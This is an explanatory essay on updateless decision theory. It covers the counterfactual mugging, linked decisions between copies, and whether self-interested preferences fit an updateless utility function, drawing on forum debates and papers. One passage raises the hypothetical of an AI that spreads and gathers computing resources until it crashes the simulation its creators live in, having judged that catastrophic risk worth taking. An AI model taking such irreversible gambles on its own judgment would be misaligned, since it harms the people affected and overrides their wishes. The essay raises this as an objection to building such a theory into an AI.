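# Self-interest and large risks in updateless decision theory

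## How updateless decision theory chooses, and what self-interest means in it

Under updateless decision theory (UDT), a rational agent should follow the plan that looked best before it had observed anything, even if its observations have since ruled out the worlds that made the plan attractive. The theory goes back to Wei Dai's 2009 post *Towards a New Decision Theory* on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. The name came later, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*. Much of the literature since then consists of forum posts and their comment threads.

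In the more familiar account of rational choice, an agent that learns something drops the possibilities its evidence excludes and rescales the probabilities of the rest. It then takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the outcomes' values, each weighted by its probability. An agent following UDT does not drop or rescale anything, and judges a plan across every world it once thought possible. The best plan may therefore include a gamble that loses in nearly all of those worlds, if the payoff in the others is large enough. Critics object that such gambles appeal only to an agent that values everyone's outcomes, and that an agent concerned with its own life would refuse them. Whether they are right depends on what UDT maximises, and on what "its own life" can mean in a calculation that starts before the agent knows where, or who, it is.

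### The rule

Fallenstein (2014), in *SUDT*, gave a stripped-down formal version of the theory. It starts from a set of possible worlds. Each world fixes everything that chance decides, such as how a coin lands, and leaves open only what the agent does. The prior gives each world a probability, which the agent holds before it makes any observation. A situation is all the information the agent has at a moment of choice, memories included, and a policy assigns an action to every situation the agent might face. A world and a policy together determine an outcome, and a utility function puts a number on that outcome. The agent then chooses the policy π that maximises

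EU(π) = Σ P(w) × U(w, π),

where the sum runs over all worlds w, P(w) is the prior probability of w, and U(w, π) is the utility of the way w turns out if the agent follows π.

An updateless agent still responds to observations, since its policy can prescribe different actions for different observations. Dai illustrated this with an urn of five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that appears. The policy with the best average score is to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, which is 5/10 at the start, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two. Ordinary Bayesian updating gives the same probabilities here because what the agent says after one sequence of draws does not affect what happens in a world with another sequence.

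### The counterfactual mugging

They differ when an action in one world does affect another. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov 2009) gives the standard example. Omega, an honest being that can predict what you will do, tells you that it tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, and Omega asks you for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if you were someone who would pay the $100 on tails.

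Before the toss, the policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once the coin has landed tails, paying just costs $100. To rule out other reasons to pay, Nesov stipulated that Omega will never return, so no reputation is at stake, and that the coin fell tails in practically all of reality, so there is no large population of parallel selves collecting the prize. An agent that updates on the toss keeps its money, while an updateless agent pays because it still gives the heads world its prior weight of one half.

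If you had known of the game in advance, you could have signed a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if you ever refused Omega. An agent that updates would want that contract to stop its later self from following its own decision rule, whereas an updateless agent would not need it. Defenders of UDT rely heavily on this point because they want a decision rule to be reflectively consistent, meaning that an agent using it would not choose to replace it.

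Omega need not be infallible. Dai wrote the case as a short program in which the agent pays if paying makes a favourable prediction sufficiently more likely. Because the $10,000 prize is a hundred times the $100 price, a willingness to pay need only raise the chance of a favourable prediction by more than one percentage point.

Whether paying is the better policy depends on the prior, however. A commenter under Nesov's post imagined "No-mega", which gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. If the agent's prior gives probability *p* to meeting No-mega and 1 − *p* to meeting Omega, paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − *p*) and refusing is worth $10,000 × *p*, so paying is better only if *p* is below about 0.33. Other commenters replied that someone standing in front of Omega has no reason to take No-mega seriously. That is true, but an agent that sets its policy from the prior can't use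 that evidence, so it can dismiss No-mega only if its prior already made No-mega unlikely.

### Choosing an action and choosing a policy

In Dai's original version, now known as UDT1, the agent chooses an action. It receives an input X containing all its memories and sense data, and considers each output Y that it might return. For each Y, it estimates how probable every possible history of its candidate worlds would be if its procedure answered X with Y, and weights each history's utility by that probability. McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes this as EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E), where E ranges over the histories and M is a "mathematical intuition" that supplies the probabilities. Dai treated M as a black box, and how it should work is an unsolved problem. The agent uses X to identify which of its answers it is now choosing, but keeps every world in the sum.

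In February 2010 Dai fixed a flaw in UDT1 by having the agent choose a policy, and he named the result UDT1.1. Suppose two copies of an agent receive the numbers 1 and 2, each presses button A or button B, and each wins $10 only if they press different buttons. Under UDT1, the copy that sees "1" considers what follows from answering "1" with A, but the calculation doesn't settle how the other copy answers "2". If itthinks the other copy is equally likely to press A or B, both buttons look equally good, and the two copies may both press A. Under UDT1.1, each copy first sets its number aside and compares the four possible mappings from numbers to buttons, two of which win. Because the copies share a procedure, they break the tie in the same way and choose the same winning mapping. Each then looks up the button for its own number. In McAllister's notation, the agent maximises EU(f) = Σ M(f,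 E) × U(E) over mappings f, and then returns f(X). This is the formula for EU(π) above with the mathematical intuition written out.

### Linked decisions

The button game contains two copies of one procedure. The mugging does too, though less obviously. One copy is the person Omega asks for money, and the other is the calculation Omega runs to predict that person. Each place in the possible worlds where the procedure runs is an instance of it. Instances that receive the same input must return the same output, just as two working calculators must agree on 7 × 8. Their decisions are therefore linked, though neither causes the other.

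Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical deterministic agents. Each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect; a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. An agent using causal decision theory, which counts only what an act causes, treats the other's move as fixed. If the other cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 2*p* and defecting is worth 2*p* + 1, so both agents defect. But identical deterministic agents make the same move, so the only possible outcomes are 2 each and 1 each. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that many decision theorists still think defection is rational, arguing that each agent does better by defecting whatever the other does.

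The players need not be identical for their decisions to be linked. Against an opponent that will match your move nine times in ten, cooperating is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, while defecting is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. Each player counts only its own score, so linked decisions give a self-interested agent a reason to cooperate, and anyone who objects to UDT on grounds of self-interest can readily accept them.

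A larger case in *SUDT* combines linked decisions with the refusal to update. Omega puts a million people, who all reason alike, in separate rooms and tosses a coin that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing heads. If it lands heads, Omega asks all of them to choose between H and T. If it lands tails, Omega asks only one, picked at random. If every answer matches the coin, Omega builds an artificial intelligence that serves humanity well; otherwise it destroys the world. If Omega asks you, updating gives you odds of about 1,000 to 1 in favour of heads, because your chance of being asked on tails was one in a million, so H looks right. But if everyone reasons this way, humanity survives only when the coin lands heads, one time in a thousand, whereas it survives 999 times in a thousand if everyone answers T. An updateless agent therefore answers T while still believing that the coin almost certainly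 landed heads.

All million people here want the same thing, survival, so a single utility function works for everyone. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) sums up the outlook as "You're all your copies at once." This is easier to accept when the copies agree about what would be good than when each wants the prize for itself.

### Whole worlds and the missing "I"

The utility function scores a whole world because of how Dai set up the problem. He pictured the universe as a program that calls the agent's decision procedure at various points in its run. The agent finds every point where the program calls it with the present input, and picks the output that makes the entire run best by its own preferences. Since that one choice takes effect at all of those points, the agent needs to score everything that follows from it, and a score for how things go "here" would leave out the effects elsewhere.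 In Dai's most general form, the utility function scores the histories of all candidate worlds together. The weighted sum over separate worlds is the special case in which what the agent wants in one world doesn't depend on what happens in another.

Suppose a world has two inhabitants, Anna, who has $10,100, and Boris, who has $40. A complete description of the world includes both facts. "I am well off" is true if Anna says it and false if Boris does, so the sentence doesn't describe the world until the speaker is specified. Preferences that can be stated only with words like "I", "here" or "now" are called indexical, and a wish that *I* be well off seems to be one of them.

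The classic illustration comes from *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979), in which the philosopher David Lewis imagined two gods who know exactly which possible world they inhabit, and hence every fact about it. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna; the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Lewis argued that each god could still fail to know which of the two he is. If we also suppose that life on the coldest mountain is miserable, such a god would know every fact about his world but not how well his own life is going.

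Lewis concluded that what we believe or want is fundamentally a property that we ascribe to ourselves, such as living on the tallest mountain. Turner (2009), in *Fitting Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, describes a man who sees someone with ink on his collar and doesn't realise that he is looking in a mirror. He thinks "his collar is stained" about the man he sees, but doesn't think "my collar is stained". Philosophers often express Lewis's idea with centred worlds, which are possible worlds with a marked individual and usually a marked time. The main rival account, Robert Stalnaker's, used only ordinary possible worlds, but according to Ninan, in *Self-Location and Other-Location*, Stalnaker later accepted a modified form of centred worlds.

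UDT requires a utility function U(w) that depends only on the world w, but a self-interested person seems to have a function V(w, *i*) that also depends on a person *i* in that world. UDT can't be applied to V until *i* is specified.

Self-interest can often be defined by naming the person. Let U(w) be Anna's wealth in world w. This is a valid function of worlds, and it is selfish in the everyday sense. In the counterfactual mugging, an updateless Anna with this utility function pays, since the $10,000 would have gone to her. So self-interest alone doesn't explain a refusal to pay. For a self-interested Anna to refuse, "my wealth" has to mean something narrower than "Anna's wealth".

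A commenter under *SUDT* offered one such meaning, in which the decider gives the same value to every outcome in worlds other than its own. Someone with those preferences who knows how the coin fell does whatever is best in the actual world and turns Omega down. Fallenstein replied that an agent's values are part of the problem description, and that it isn't a decision theory's job to constrain them. That is fair as far as it goes, but the commenter's utility function depends on which world the decider finds itself in, whereas Anna's can be written down before she has seen anything. If Anna has a perfect copy, even her name doesn't settle whose interests count, because there are two Annas and each means herself. For this reason, Dai doubted in the same thread that UDT is compatible with selfishness at all.

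The missing centre also affects beliefs, for which there are two competing principles. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), an observer reasons as though chance had picked her from all the observers who might have existed, so a world gains probability in proportion to the number of observers in her situation. If a fair coin creates one such observer on heads and two on tails, an observer who knows only this gives heads a probability of 1/3. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), she reasons as though chance had picked her from the observers who exist in the actual world, so a world does not gain probability merely by containing more of them. She then gives heads a probability of 1/2. An updateless agent uses neither principle to choose its policy, but its bets can look as if it had used one of them. In Stuart Armstrong's anthropic decision theory, which one depends on what the agent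 values.

### Self-interest, impartiality and aversion to risk

Impartial preferences avoid the difficulty because they don't refer to an "I". An impartial agent might rank worlds by total welfare, the sum of how well everyone's life goes, or by average welfare, that sum divided by the number of people. Suppose Anna and nine others each have a welfare of 5 in a small world, while in a large world Anna has 9 and ninety-nine others have 4 each. The large world has the higher total, 405 against 50, but the lower average, 4.05 against 5. If Anna cares only about herself, she prefers the large world, as an agent who ranks by total welfare would. If her welfare in the large world were 2 instead of 9, she would prefer the small world, but neither impartial ranking would change, because the large world's total would fall only to 398 and its average to 3.98.

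Risk aversion is separate from both. A risk-averse agent prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average payoff. In expected utility theory, this is because each further unit of the good adds less utility than the one before, no matter whose good it is. In Dai's program for the mugging, the agent starts with a balance of $100. Paying leaves it with $0 or $10,100, depending on the coin, and refusing leaves it with $100 either way. If utility is the square root of the balance, paying has an expected utility of about 50 and refusing has a utility of 10, so this mildly risk-averse agent pays. If utility is the logarithm of the balance, an even chance of ending with nothing is infinitely bad, so the agent refuses however large the prize is. It refuses without updating on anything, and it would also refuse if the money belonged to a famine relief fund.

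## The case for large risks and the objection from self-interest

A large risk here means an action with a likely personal loss and a small chance of a very large, lasting benefit. The argument that an updateless agent should take such risks starts from the formula for EU(π). To compare a risky policy with a safe one, the agent works out how much better or worse each possible world goes under the risky policy, multiplies that difference by the world's prior probability, and adds up the results. Worlds that go equally well under both policies don't affect the comparison. An improbable world can therefore determine which policy is better if the choice makes a big enough difference there.

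Suppose the risky policy loses one unit of value in 999 worlds out of 1,000 but gains a million units in the remaining one. The expected loss is about 1 unit and the expected gain is 1,000, so the agent should take the risk even though it will almost certainly lose. If the favourable world had a prior probability of one in a billion, the expected gain would be only a thousandth of a unit, and the agent should decline.

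So far this is ordinary expected-value reasoning. UDT adds that the agent never drops the high-stakes world from the sum, even after seeing evidence against it. This supports taking large risks only when the stakes differ greatly between worlds. In the million-rooms case in *SUDT*, survival is at stake however the coin lands, so the updateless agent bets on the more probable result.

### The dispute in "Irrationality Game III"

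Both the argument and the objection came up in *Irrationality Game III*, a 2014 LessWrong thread where participants posted claims with probabilities for others to vote on. One participant, drnickbone (comments collected in *All of drnickbone's Comments + Replies*), claimed with 90% confidence that the universe is finite and not much bigger than the region we observe, and that the few civilisations before ours never expanded into space. drnickbone reasoned that in a much larger universe, some civilisations would have spread between the stars and nearly all observers would belong to them, so the fact that we don't is evidence against such a universe.

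Another commenter, Squark, thought this kind of inference led to bad bets. Suppose a fair coin lands heads and someone makes you into ten billion copies, leaving one in the Milky Way and sending the rest to the Andromeda galaxy. If it lands tails, you stay in the Milky Way and nobody copies you. The person in the Milky Way knows where they are but not how the coin fell. By drnickbone's reasoning, being in the Milky Way is overwhelming evidence for tails, so that person should accept a bet that wins $1 on tails and loses $1,000 on heads. Before the toss, however, the bet is worth 0.5 × $1 − 0.5 × $1,000 = −$499.50. (Squark's comment has the two payoffs the wrong way round, but the argument only works this way, and the reply assumes a loss on heads.)

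The reply was that the answer depends on what you care about. drnickbone cared about roughly the average welfare of future copies. On heads, one copy loses $1,000, which averages out to a ten-millionth of a dollar per copy, so the bet gains about 50 cents on average and is worth taking. Squark preferred to add up value across a future light cone, which is everything an event at a given place and time can still affect. Squark gave less weight to later value and more to simpler possible universes.

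drnickbone then turned the same style of argument against Squark. Imagine that every observer gets the chance to bet on being in a simulation, winning $1 if they are and losing $1,000 if they aren't. Suppose also that only one possible universe in a trillion is packed with computers simulating observers. An agent that adds up everyone's winnings should still take the bet if the packed universe contains enough of them. With these numbers, it needs more than 10^15 simulated observers for each observer in an ordinary universe. The agent would then be betting on something it considered wildly improbable, because so many instances would collect if it were true.

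Squark called this a very good point and replied with the step that the case for large risks depends on. If no physical limit or near-universal catastrophe prevents it, our own descendants might build a universe full of computing material. Any decision that could affect whether that happens, or what such a future is like, then has enormous expected value, even if its influence is slight. Squark concluded that we should make decisions with long-term impact as if we were not in a simulation, and purely short-term decisions as if we were.

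This is consistent because the two kinds of decision have different consequences. If every instance chooses between two chocolate bars, the simulated instances may eat most of the chocolate because there are so many of them. If every instance chooses whether to work for the distant future, most of the value depends on the instance outside the simulation, because a simulated world lasts only as long as someone keeps its computer running. Even if a billion simulated instances each waste one unit of effort, an expected gain of a trillion units outside is greater than the total loss.

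The commenters also disagreed about whether an agent has a probability of being simulated. Squark thought the question meaningless because some copies of the agent are simulations and others are not. drnickbone defined the probability as the fraction of a unit of utility you would bet to receive one unit if you are simulated. Squark objected that this fraction depends on how the winnings of different copies add up, and that nothing determines whether two identical simulations should count once or twice. An agent that wants only to make paperclips has a utility function that counts paperclips, not copies of itself.

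Money complicates the bet too. Squark pointed out that accepting it would be a mistake if the $1,000 could have been spent on something with long-term impact, because the instance outside the simulation would give up much more than $1,000 worth of value. drnickbone agreed and suggested betting with goods that nobody can invest, such as chocolate bars or vouchers for a cinema trip that week. The two therefore held similar views on short-term bets.

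Two features of Squark's view are important to the argument. One is how quickly future value loses weight. If that weight halved every century, a benefit ten thousand years away would count for almost nothing, and the large stakes would disappear. Squark allowed a steep discount within each light cone, but also summed over light cones that start later in the same universe. This made the effective discount only slightly steeper than 1/*t*, where *t* is the time that has passed, and a very large future can outweigh that.

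The other is the prior. drnickbone asked whether an agent that reasons about all possible worlds must keep doing so even if the evidence suggests that only one exists, and thought this would be dogmatic. Squark replied that all reasoning needs some starting point, such as a preference for simpler hypotheses. But drnickbone saw that preference as only a way to set initial weights, which later evidence should be able to change. The worry counts somewhat against the argument for large risks. Evidence can show an updateless agent that its present choice has no effect on some high-stakes world, but if the choice does have an effect there, no evidence reduces that world's weight. So an agent whose prior exaggerates the chance of a vast future will keep overvaluing gambles on it.

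### The objection

When Squark repeated that actions outside a simulation could have a huge impact, drnickbone objected that Squark's conclusion follows only if the utility function is very impartial, so that benefits to the universe dominate benefits to "me" or "us". In drnickbone's example, someone works hard to bring about a friendly artificial intelligence and succeeds. The AI spreads and gathers computing resources until the simulation they are all living in runs out of memory, crashes and gets switched off. An impartial agent may accept that danger because of what the same work would achieve outside a simulation, but the people inside have little reason to welcome it. drnickbone suggested that UDT may be unable to represent selfish preferences at all, and may suit saints better than ordinary human beings. In that case we might not want to build it into an AI, which could decide that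 crashing our simulation was a risk worth taking.

The objection doesn't depend on the simulation in the example. The benefit in a high-stakes world is enormous because so many people share it, most of whom aren't born yet. The agent gets at most one share, and may die before the benefits arrive, but it bears the loss in nearly every world. If the agent counts only its own outcome, the benefit that was supposed to outweigh the small probability is no longer enormous.

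Someone who argues this way changes only U and can accept the rest of UDT. They can still use the prior, keep every world in the sum and treat linked decisions as a single choice. Replying that an agent should follow the policy it would have committed to in advance doesn't answer the objection. If Anna cares only about herself and expects, before she has observed anything, to lose by a gamble, she has no reason to commit to taking it.

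The simulation example is less clear on this point than it looks, because drnickbone used two different ideas of who "you" are. In the betting argument, "you" meant all linked instances, and a bet was good for you if those instances gained overall. In the crash example, "us" meant the inhabitants of one simulation. If Anna counts her copy outside the simulation as herself, her self-interest includes that copy's prospects, and the copy may gain a great deal. Squark thought UDT could easily represent selfishness by giving more weight to people "of a very particular type", meaning you, but this doesn't settle which copies belong to the type.

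### A gamble with one instance

A case with only one instance avoids that question. An agent can give up 1 unit to take a gamble that succeeds with probability 0.01. If it succeeds, everyone together gains 10^10 units, of which the agent receives 50. The agent loses the 1 unit either way. It has no copies, and nobody predicts its choice.

For an impartial agent that adds up everyone's welfare, the expected benefit is 0.01 × 10^10 = 10^8 units and the cost is 1, so it accepts. For a self-interested agent, the expected benefit is only 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 units, so it expects to lose half a unit and refuses. The two agents agree about the probabilities and use the same rule. The self-interested agent values each unit equally, so its refusal doesn't come from risk aversion.

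Now suppose success is worth 10,000 units to the agent, perhaps because it would live much longer. The expected benefit is then 100 units, compared with the 1 unit it gives up, so the self-interested agent accepts too. It will still lose its unit 99 times out of 100. At a 1% chance of success, the break-even personal benefit is 100 units. With a personal benefit of 50, the agent would accept if the chance were above 2%. Self-interest reduces the benefit that the agent counts, which raises the probability of success it requires, but it doesn't by itself rule out a gamble that will probably fail. A utility function with an upper bound might, but an impartial agent could have one too.

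The gap between the two agents is still very wide. An impartial agent breaks even on this gamble at a probability of one in ten billion, and a self-interested agent that stands to gain 10,000 units does so at one in ten thousand. At a probability of one in a million, the impartial agent accepts, with an expected benefit of 10,000 units, while the self-interested agent expects to get back only a hundredth of a unit and refuses. So the objection holds for a large class of gambles, including many that impartial agents would find very attractive.

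The objection requires the agent to be very selfish, though. In the original case, the personal benefit is 50 units. If the agent gives other people's benefits a fraction *k* of the weight it gives its own, it accepts when 0.01 × (50 + *k* × 10^10) is greater than 1, so *k* must be greater than about five billionths. An agent just below that threshold would not give up one unit of its own to provide strangers with 200 million. Hardly anyone is that selfish. But many people's concern for strangers doesn't grow in proportion to the number helped, so they could refuse the gamble without being nearly that selfish.

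An impartial agent won't necessarily accept the gamble either. If the population is the same size whatever happens, ranking worlds by average welfare gives the same answer as ranking them by total welfare, because the loss and the gain are divided by the same number of people. But suppose there are a billion people with a welfare of 5 each, and the 10^10 units would come from creating ten billion more people with a welfare of 1 each. Success would raise the total from 5 billion to 15 billion but reduce the average from 5 to about 1.4. An agent that cares about the average would refuse even if it risked nothing by accepting. The vast futures in Squark's argument are valuable largely because they contain so many people, so an impartial agent's response to the argument depends a great deal on whether it cares about total or average welfare.

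### When refusing to update makes a difference

Updating would not change any of the answers in the single-instance case. Suppose the agent's prior gave a probability of 0.2 to ever being offered the gamble. Before the offer, the policy of accepting has an expected benefit to the self-interested agent of 0.2 × 0.01 × 50 = 0.1 units and an expected loss of 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 units. After the offer, an agent that updates drops the worlds in which nobody makes it and rescales the probabilities of the rest. This multiplies both numbers by five, to 0.5 and 1, so the loss still exceeds the benefit. The impartial agent's numbers are much larger, but rescaling doesn't change which of them is greater either. An objection to the impartial agent's answer is therefore an objection to its values or to maximising expected value, and switching to a theory that updates would not resolve it.

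Suppose the draw that decides the gamble takes place before the agent pays, and the agent learns that the draw failed. Paying would now be pointless, even for an updateless agent. Its sum still includes the worlds in which the draw succeeded, but paying has no effect on them. Updatelessness makes a difference when an action does affect a world that the evidence has ruled out.

We can now add a predictor like Omega in the counterfactual mugging. It provides the benefit after a successful draw only if the agent would have given up its unit after a failed one. When the draw fails, an agent that updates still keeps its unit. An impartial updateless agent gives it up, because the policy of doing so has an expected benefit of 10^8 units and an expected loss of 0.99. In this case the refusal to update does produce the sacrifice, and the agent makes it knowing that the draw has failed.

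Even here, whether a self-interested updateless agent pays depends on the size of its personal stake. If it would have received 50 units, the policy of paying is worth 0.5 − 0.99 = −0.49 units to it, so it refuses. If it would have received 10,000, the policy is worth about 99 units, so it pays. This assumes that its self-interest extends to worlds it now knows are not actual, as Anna's did in the counterfactual mugging.

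Links between instances in the same world can make a self-interested agent more willing to take risks. Suppose a thousand people use the same decision procedure, receive the same information, and can each pay 1 unit towards a project. Each payment adds 0.0001 to the probability that the project succeeds, and success is worth 50 units to each person. Someone who treats the other payments as fixed expects to gain only 0.005 units from paying, so they keep the money. But all thousand must decide alike, so either nobody pays or everyone does. If everyone pays, the project has a 10% chance of success, and each person gets an expected benefit of 5 units for a cost of 1. They should therefore all pay, even though the project will probably fail and even if none of them cares about the others.

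## The view that self-interest does not fit an updateless utility function

Wei Dai suspected that UDT could not represent selfish preferences several years before drnickbone raised the same worry. Dai thinks an updateless agent can't have a preference of the form "let *me* be well off", where "me" means whoever is doing the thinking, though he doesn't deny that it can favour one person over everyone else. If you want someone to give you a chocolate bar, UDT can't use that wish until you convert it into a wish that the bar go to X, where X is a detailed description of your body, and the disagreement is over whether this conversion loses anything.

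### Three designs for a selfish agent

In *Where do selfish values come from?* (2011), Dai observed that people seem to care more about themselves than about others. Commenters pointed out that evolution would produce such creatures. Dai agreed, but he wanted to know how selfishness works as a decision procedure, or how you would program it. He found three candidate designs in existing theory.

One design makes utility depend on the agent's own perceptions. Dai's model for it was AIXI, a theoretical agent defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI treats its environment as an unknown computer program that receives its actions and returns observations and rewards. It starts with all such programs, giving shorter ones more weight, and discards any whose output conflicts with what it has observed. It then takes the actions with the highest expected reward under the remaining programs.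 Since the reward is one of its inputs, what happens to anyone else matters to AIXI only if it affects those inputs. A commenter contrasted this with preferences about the world, using the example of someone who cares how many ducks live in a pond near their childhood home. That person wants there to be ducks even if they never see the pond again. If only their perceptions counted, a drug that made them see ducks would do just as well.

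When creating an agent, a designer could instead give it a fixed utility function over worlds, as UDT requires, that includes a detailed description of the agent. Anna's preference for worlds in which Anna is wealthy has this form.

The remaining design also ranks worlds, but its utility function covers fewer people as the agent learns. In Dai's version, the agent starts by caring about everyone, and after each observation it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation. Suppose there are 1,024 people, and half of those the agent still cares about share each new observation. The agent cares about 512 people after one observation, 32 after five, and only itself after ten. It becomes selfish without needing a description of itself. However, it would still care about a perfect duplicate in identical surroundings, because the duplicate would make all the same observations.

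### Why two of the designs undermine themselves

Dai argued that the perception-based agent and the narrowing agent are not reflectively consistent, because both refuse to pay in the counterfactual mugging. Before the toss, either agent would have wanted to bind its later self to pay. Once the coin has landed tails, the perception-based agent discards the environments in which it landed heads, so paying only reduces its reward. The narrowing agent stops caring about the person who would have received the $10,000, because that person saw heads.

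Some commenters doubted that this was true of AIXI itself. One defended Dai with a simplified AIXI that considers just two environments, one for each side of the coin, and gives each a probability of one half. When this agent sees tails, the probability of the heads environment drops to zero, so it keeps its money. But the real AIXI considers programs that generate observations, and it would have to learn the rules of Omega's game from those observations. Another commenter suggested that the programs consistent with such an experience might also lead AIXI to pay. AIXI also considers only programs that a computer could run, and no computer can run AIXI itself, so it can't accurately model Omega simulating it. It is therefore unclear what the real AIXI would do.

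Another suggestion was that AIXI would pay if it counted the winnings of its copies across many universes. The reply was to replace the coin with the quadrillionth digit of pi and have Omega decide by whether that digit is odd or even. The digit is the same in every universe, so if the agent has lost, no copy of it has won. An agent that doesn't yet know the digit would still do well to commit to paying.

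### The copying case

One commenter saw no right answer to the counterfactual mugging and asked whether that problem was the only objection to the perception-based design. Dai offered a case that involves neither Omega nor unreal worlds. In it, someone is about to copy you, and afterwards one of the two copies will choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy.

Before the copying, an egoist may regard both copies as its future selves and give itself an even chance of being either. It then expects 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 units if the chooser takes the single unit, and 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1 unit if the chooser gives, so it wants the chooser to give. After the copying, the chooser knows which copy it is. Taking brings it 1 unit and giving brings it nothing, so it takes. The egoist can foresee this, so before the copying it would want to become a different kind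 of agent.

The result doesn't depend on dividing concern evenly between the copies. An egoist that identified only with its original body would want the duplicate to give 2 units to the original if the duplicate became the chooser. But the duplicate would also be an egoist and would take 1 unit for itself.

Linked decisions don't help, because only one copy has a choice. If both copies faced the same choice and had to decide alike, each would get 2 units by giving and 1 by taking, so even selfish copies would give. With a single chooser, giving means that the chooser forgoes 1 unit and the other copy gets 2. The narrowing agent has the same problem as the egoist. It cares about both copies until the chooser learns that it is the chooser, and then it stops caring about the other copy, which hasn't learned the same thing about itself.

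A fixed utility function prevents the reversal, whichever individuals it counts. If it counts both copies equally, giving scores 2 and taking scores 1, both before and after the copying. If it counts only the original body, the original takes 1 unit if it is the one choosing, and the duplicate gives the original 2 units if the duplicate is choosing. This is bad for the duplicate, but the agent never wants to override its later choice. Dai has since written that a UDT agent may value different copies differently, as long as the weights do not change with what it observes. So his claim in another thread that UDT "essentially forces an agent to be altruistic to its copies" is too strong if it means that every copy must count.

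### Pointing to oneself

If the fixed design is consistent, selfish people might be agents of that kind. Dai objected that we aren't born with detailed descriptions of ourselves in our brains, but he allowed that we might have started out as perception-based or narrowing agents and later changed ourselves into fixed ones. A narrowing agent would have a reason to do this, since its current values would be better served if they stopped changing. Dai left open whether it should freeze its values at that point or return them to where they started.

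Several commenters thought that a selfish agent does not need a description of itself. A preference can point to the person who has it, much as a number in a computer's memory can mark a position in one of its files. The number still leads to the same data if you move the computer, but if you copy the number to another computer, it leads to whatever that machine has in the same position. Similarly, "me" can refer to Anna when Anna thinks it and to Boris when Boris does, though neither was born with a description of themselves. One commenter added that if people did need a description, they could work one out from memory and from accounts of their own behaviour.

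This is a good answer to Dai's claim about humans. It explains how a baby could grow up selfish, and it gives the right result for anyone who is never copied. But it doesn't help with the copying case. The duplicate inherits the pointer, which in its head refers to the duplicate. The two copies would then state the same preference but want different outcomes, which is how the conflict arose. You could avoid this by replacing the pointer, before the copying, with the specific person it refers to. But you would then have a fixed utility function, and the duplicate would have to accept that "me" in its inherited values refers to someone else.

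Another commenter suggested treating selfishness as a goal about which the agent has incomplete information. The agent wants to benefit a certain individual and learns who that is. Its observations then change its beliefs but not its goal, so it has no reason to stop learning. The commenter noticed that this more or less brings back the fixed design. The approach works well when the agent is unsure what the world is like. But if both copies exist in the same world, an agent could, like either of Lewis's two gods, know everything about that world and still not know which copy it was.

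### Caring about a particular individual

One commenter replied more directly that Dai had made selfishness sound stranger than it is. In the usual sense, the commenter said, selfishness means caring about the welfare of a particular individual, including that individual's counterfactual instances. Such a preference ranks worlds, and a reflectively consistent agent can have it. The commenter suspected that Dai was using "selfish" to mean "not updateless".

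Dai answered that he was proposing the failure to be updateless as an explanation of selfishness, not as its definition. By "selfish" he meant caring about a particular individual who happens to be oneself. The last condition was essential because it was the part he thought needed explaining. A commenter then asked whether the agent had to be the person it cared about, or could be a device in that person's backpack or a program working for them over the internet.

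In the backpack case, Anna carries a device that ranks worlds by Anna's welfare, so she and the device have the same goal. If she gives it to Boris, it still promotes Anna's welfare. But if its goal were "the welfare of whoever is carrying me", it would start promoting Boris's. UDT can accommodate both goals, since a complete description of a world includes who is carrying the device. It can't accommodate a goal whose beneficiary changes depending on who is evaluating the same world.

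For most large risks, the ordinary preference is enough. The self-interested agent in the one-instance gamble needed only a fixed utility function and its prior to refuse, so the objection from self-interest doesn't depend on Dai's claim. Dai's claim matters when the person taking the risk has copies or simulations who could receive the benefit instead, as in drnickbone's crashing simulation. Its inhabitants wanted *this* simulation to keep running, and a utility function over worlds can represent that wish only if it has some way to identify the simulation other than "the one we are in".

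### The simulated and the real chooser

Dai worked through a case of this sort in the comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), a post by the philosopher William MacAskill. Functional decision theory is a close relative of UDT. In MacAskill's example, Bomb, you must take one of two boxes. Right costs $100 and Left is free, but a predictor has put a bomb in Left if a simulation of you took Right. The predictor errs only once in a trillion trillion cases. You can see a bomb in Left, and you will burn slowly to death if you take it. According to MacAskill, functional decision theory tells you to take Left anyway, which he thought was plainly wrong.

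Abram Demski, defending the theory, compared the complaint to that of a gambler who has just lost a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour. Demski thought the bet was still a good one. A policy of taking Left saves $100 almost every time, and its expected harm is the badness of burning to death divided by 10^24. Taking Left is therefore the better policy unless burning to death is worse than losing $10^26.

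Dai thought that one version of MacAskill's argument works, at least for humans. The argument depends on what the simulation sees. If the simulation sees no bomb, your policy can be to take Left when it is empty and Right when it isn't. The simulation then takes Left, so Left can contain a bomb only if the predictor has made a mistake. In that case, UDT also recommends that you pay the $100 and live.

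If the simulation does see a bomb, then when you see one, you can't tell whether you are the simulation or the real person. If your values are indexically selfish, you can reason that if you are the simulation, it will end as soon as you choose, so your choice doesn't matter to you. If you are real, taking Left will kill you, so you should take Right. UDT recommends Left, because the simulation and the real person follow the same policy, and the simulation's choice of Left almost always keeps the bomb out of the real person's box.

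UDT still favours Left if the utility function gives the simulation no weight, since the real person is the one who saves the $100. To favour Right, the agent must care specifically about whoever is now looking at the bomb, and not about how the same real person would have fared if the predictor had been right. This is narrower than ordinary selfishness. It also explains why Bomb, where the person who burns gets nothing in return, is harder to accept than the Prisoner's Dilemma between identical agents, where each agent benefits from the choice they share.

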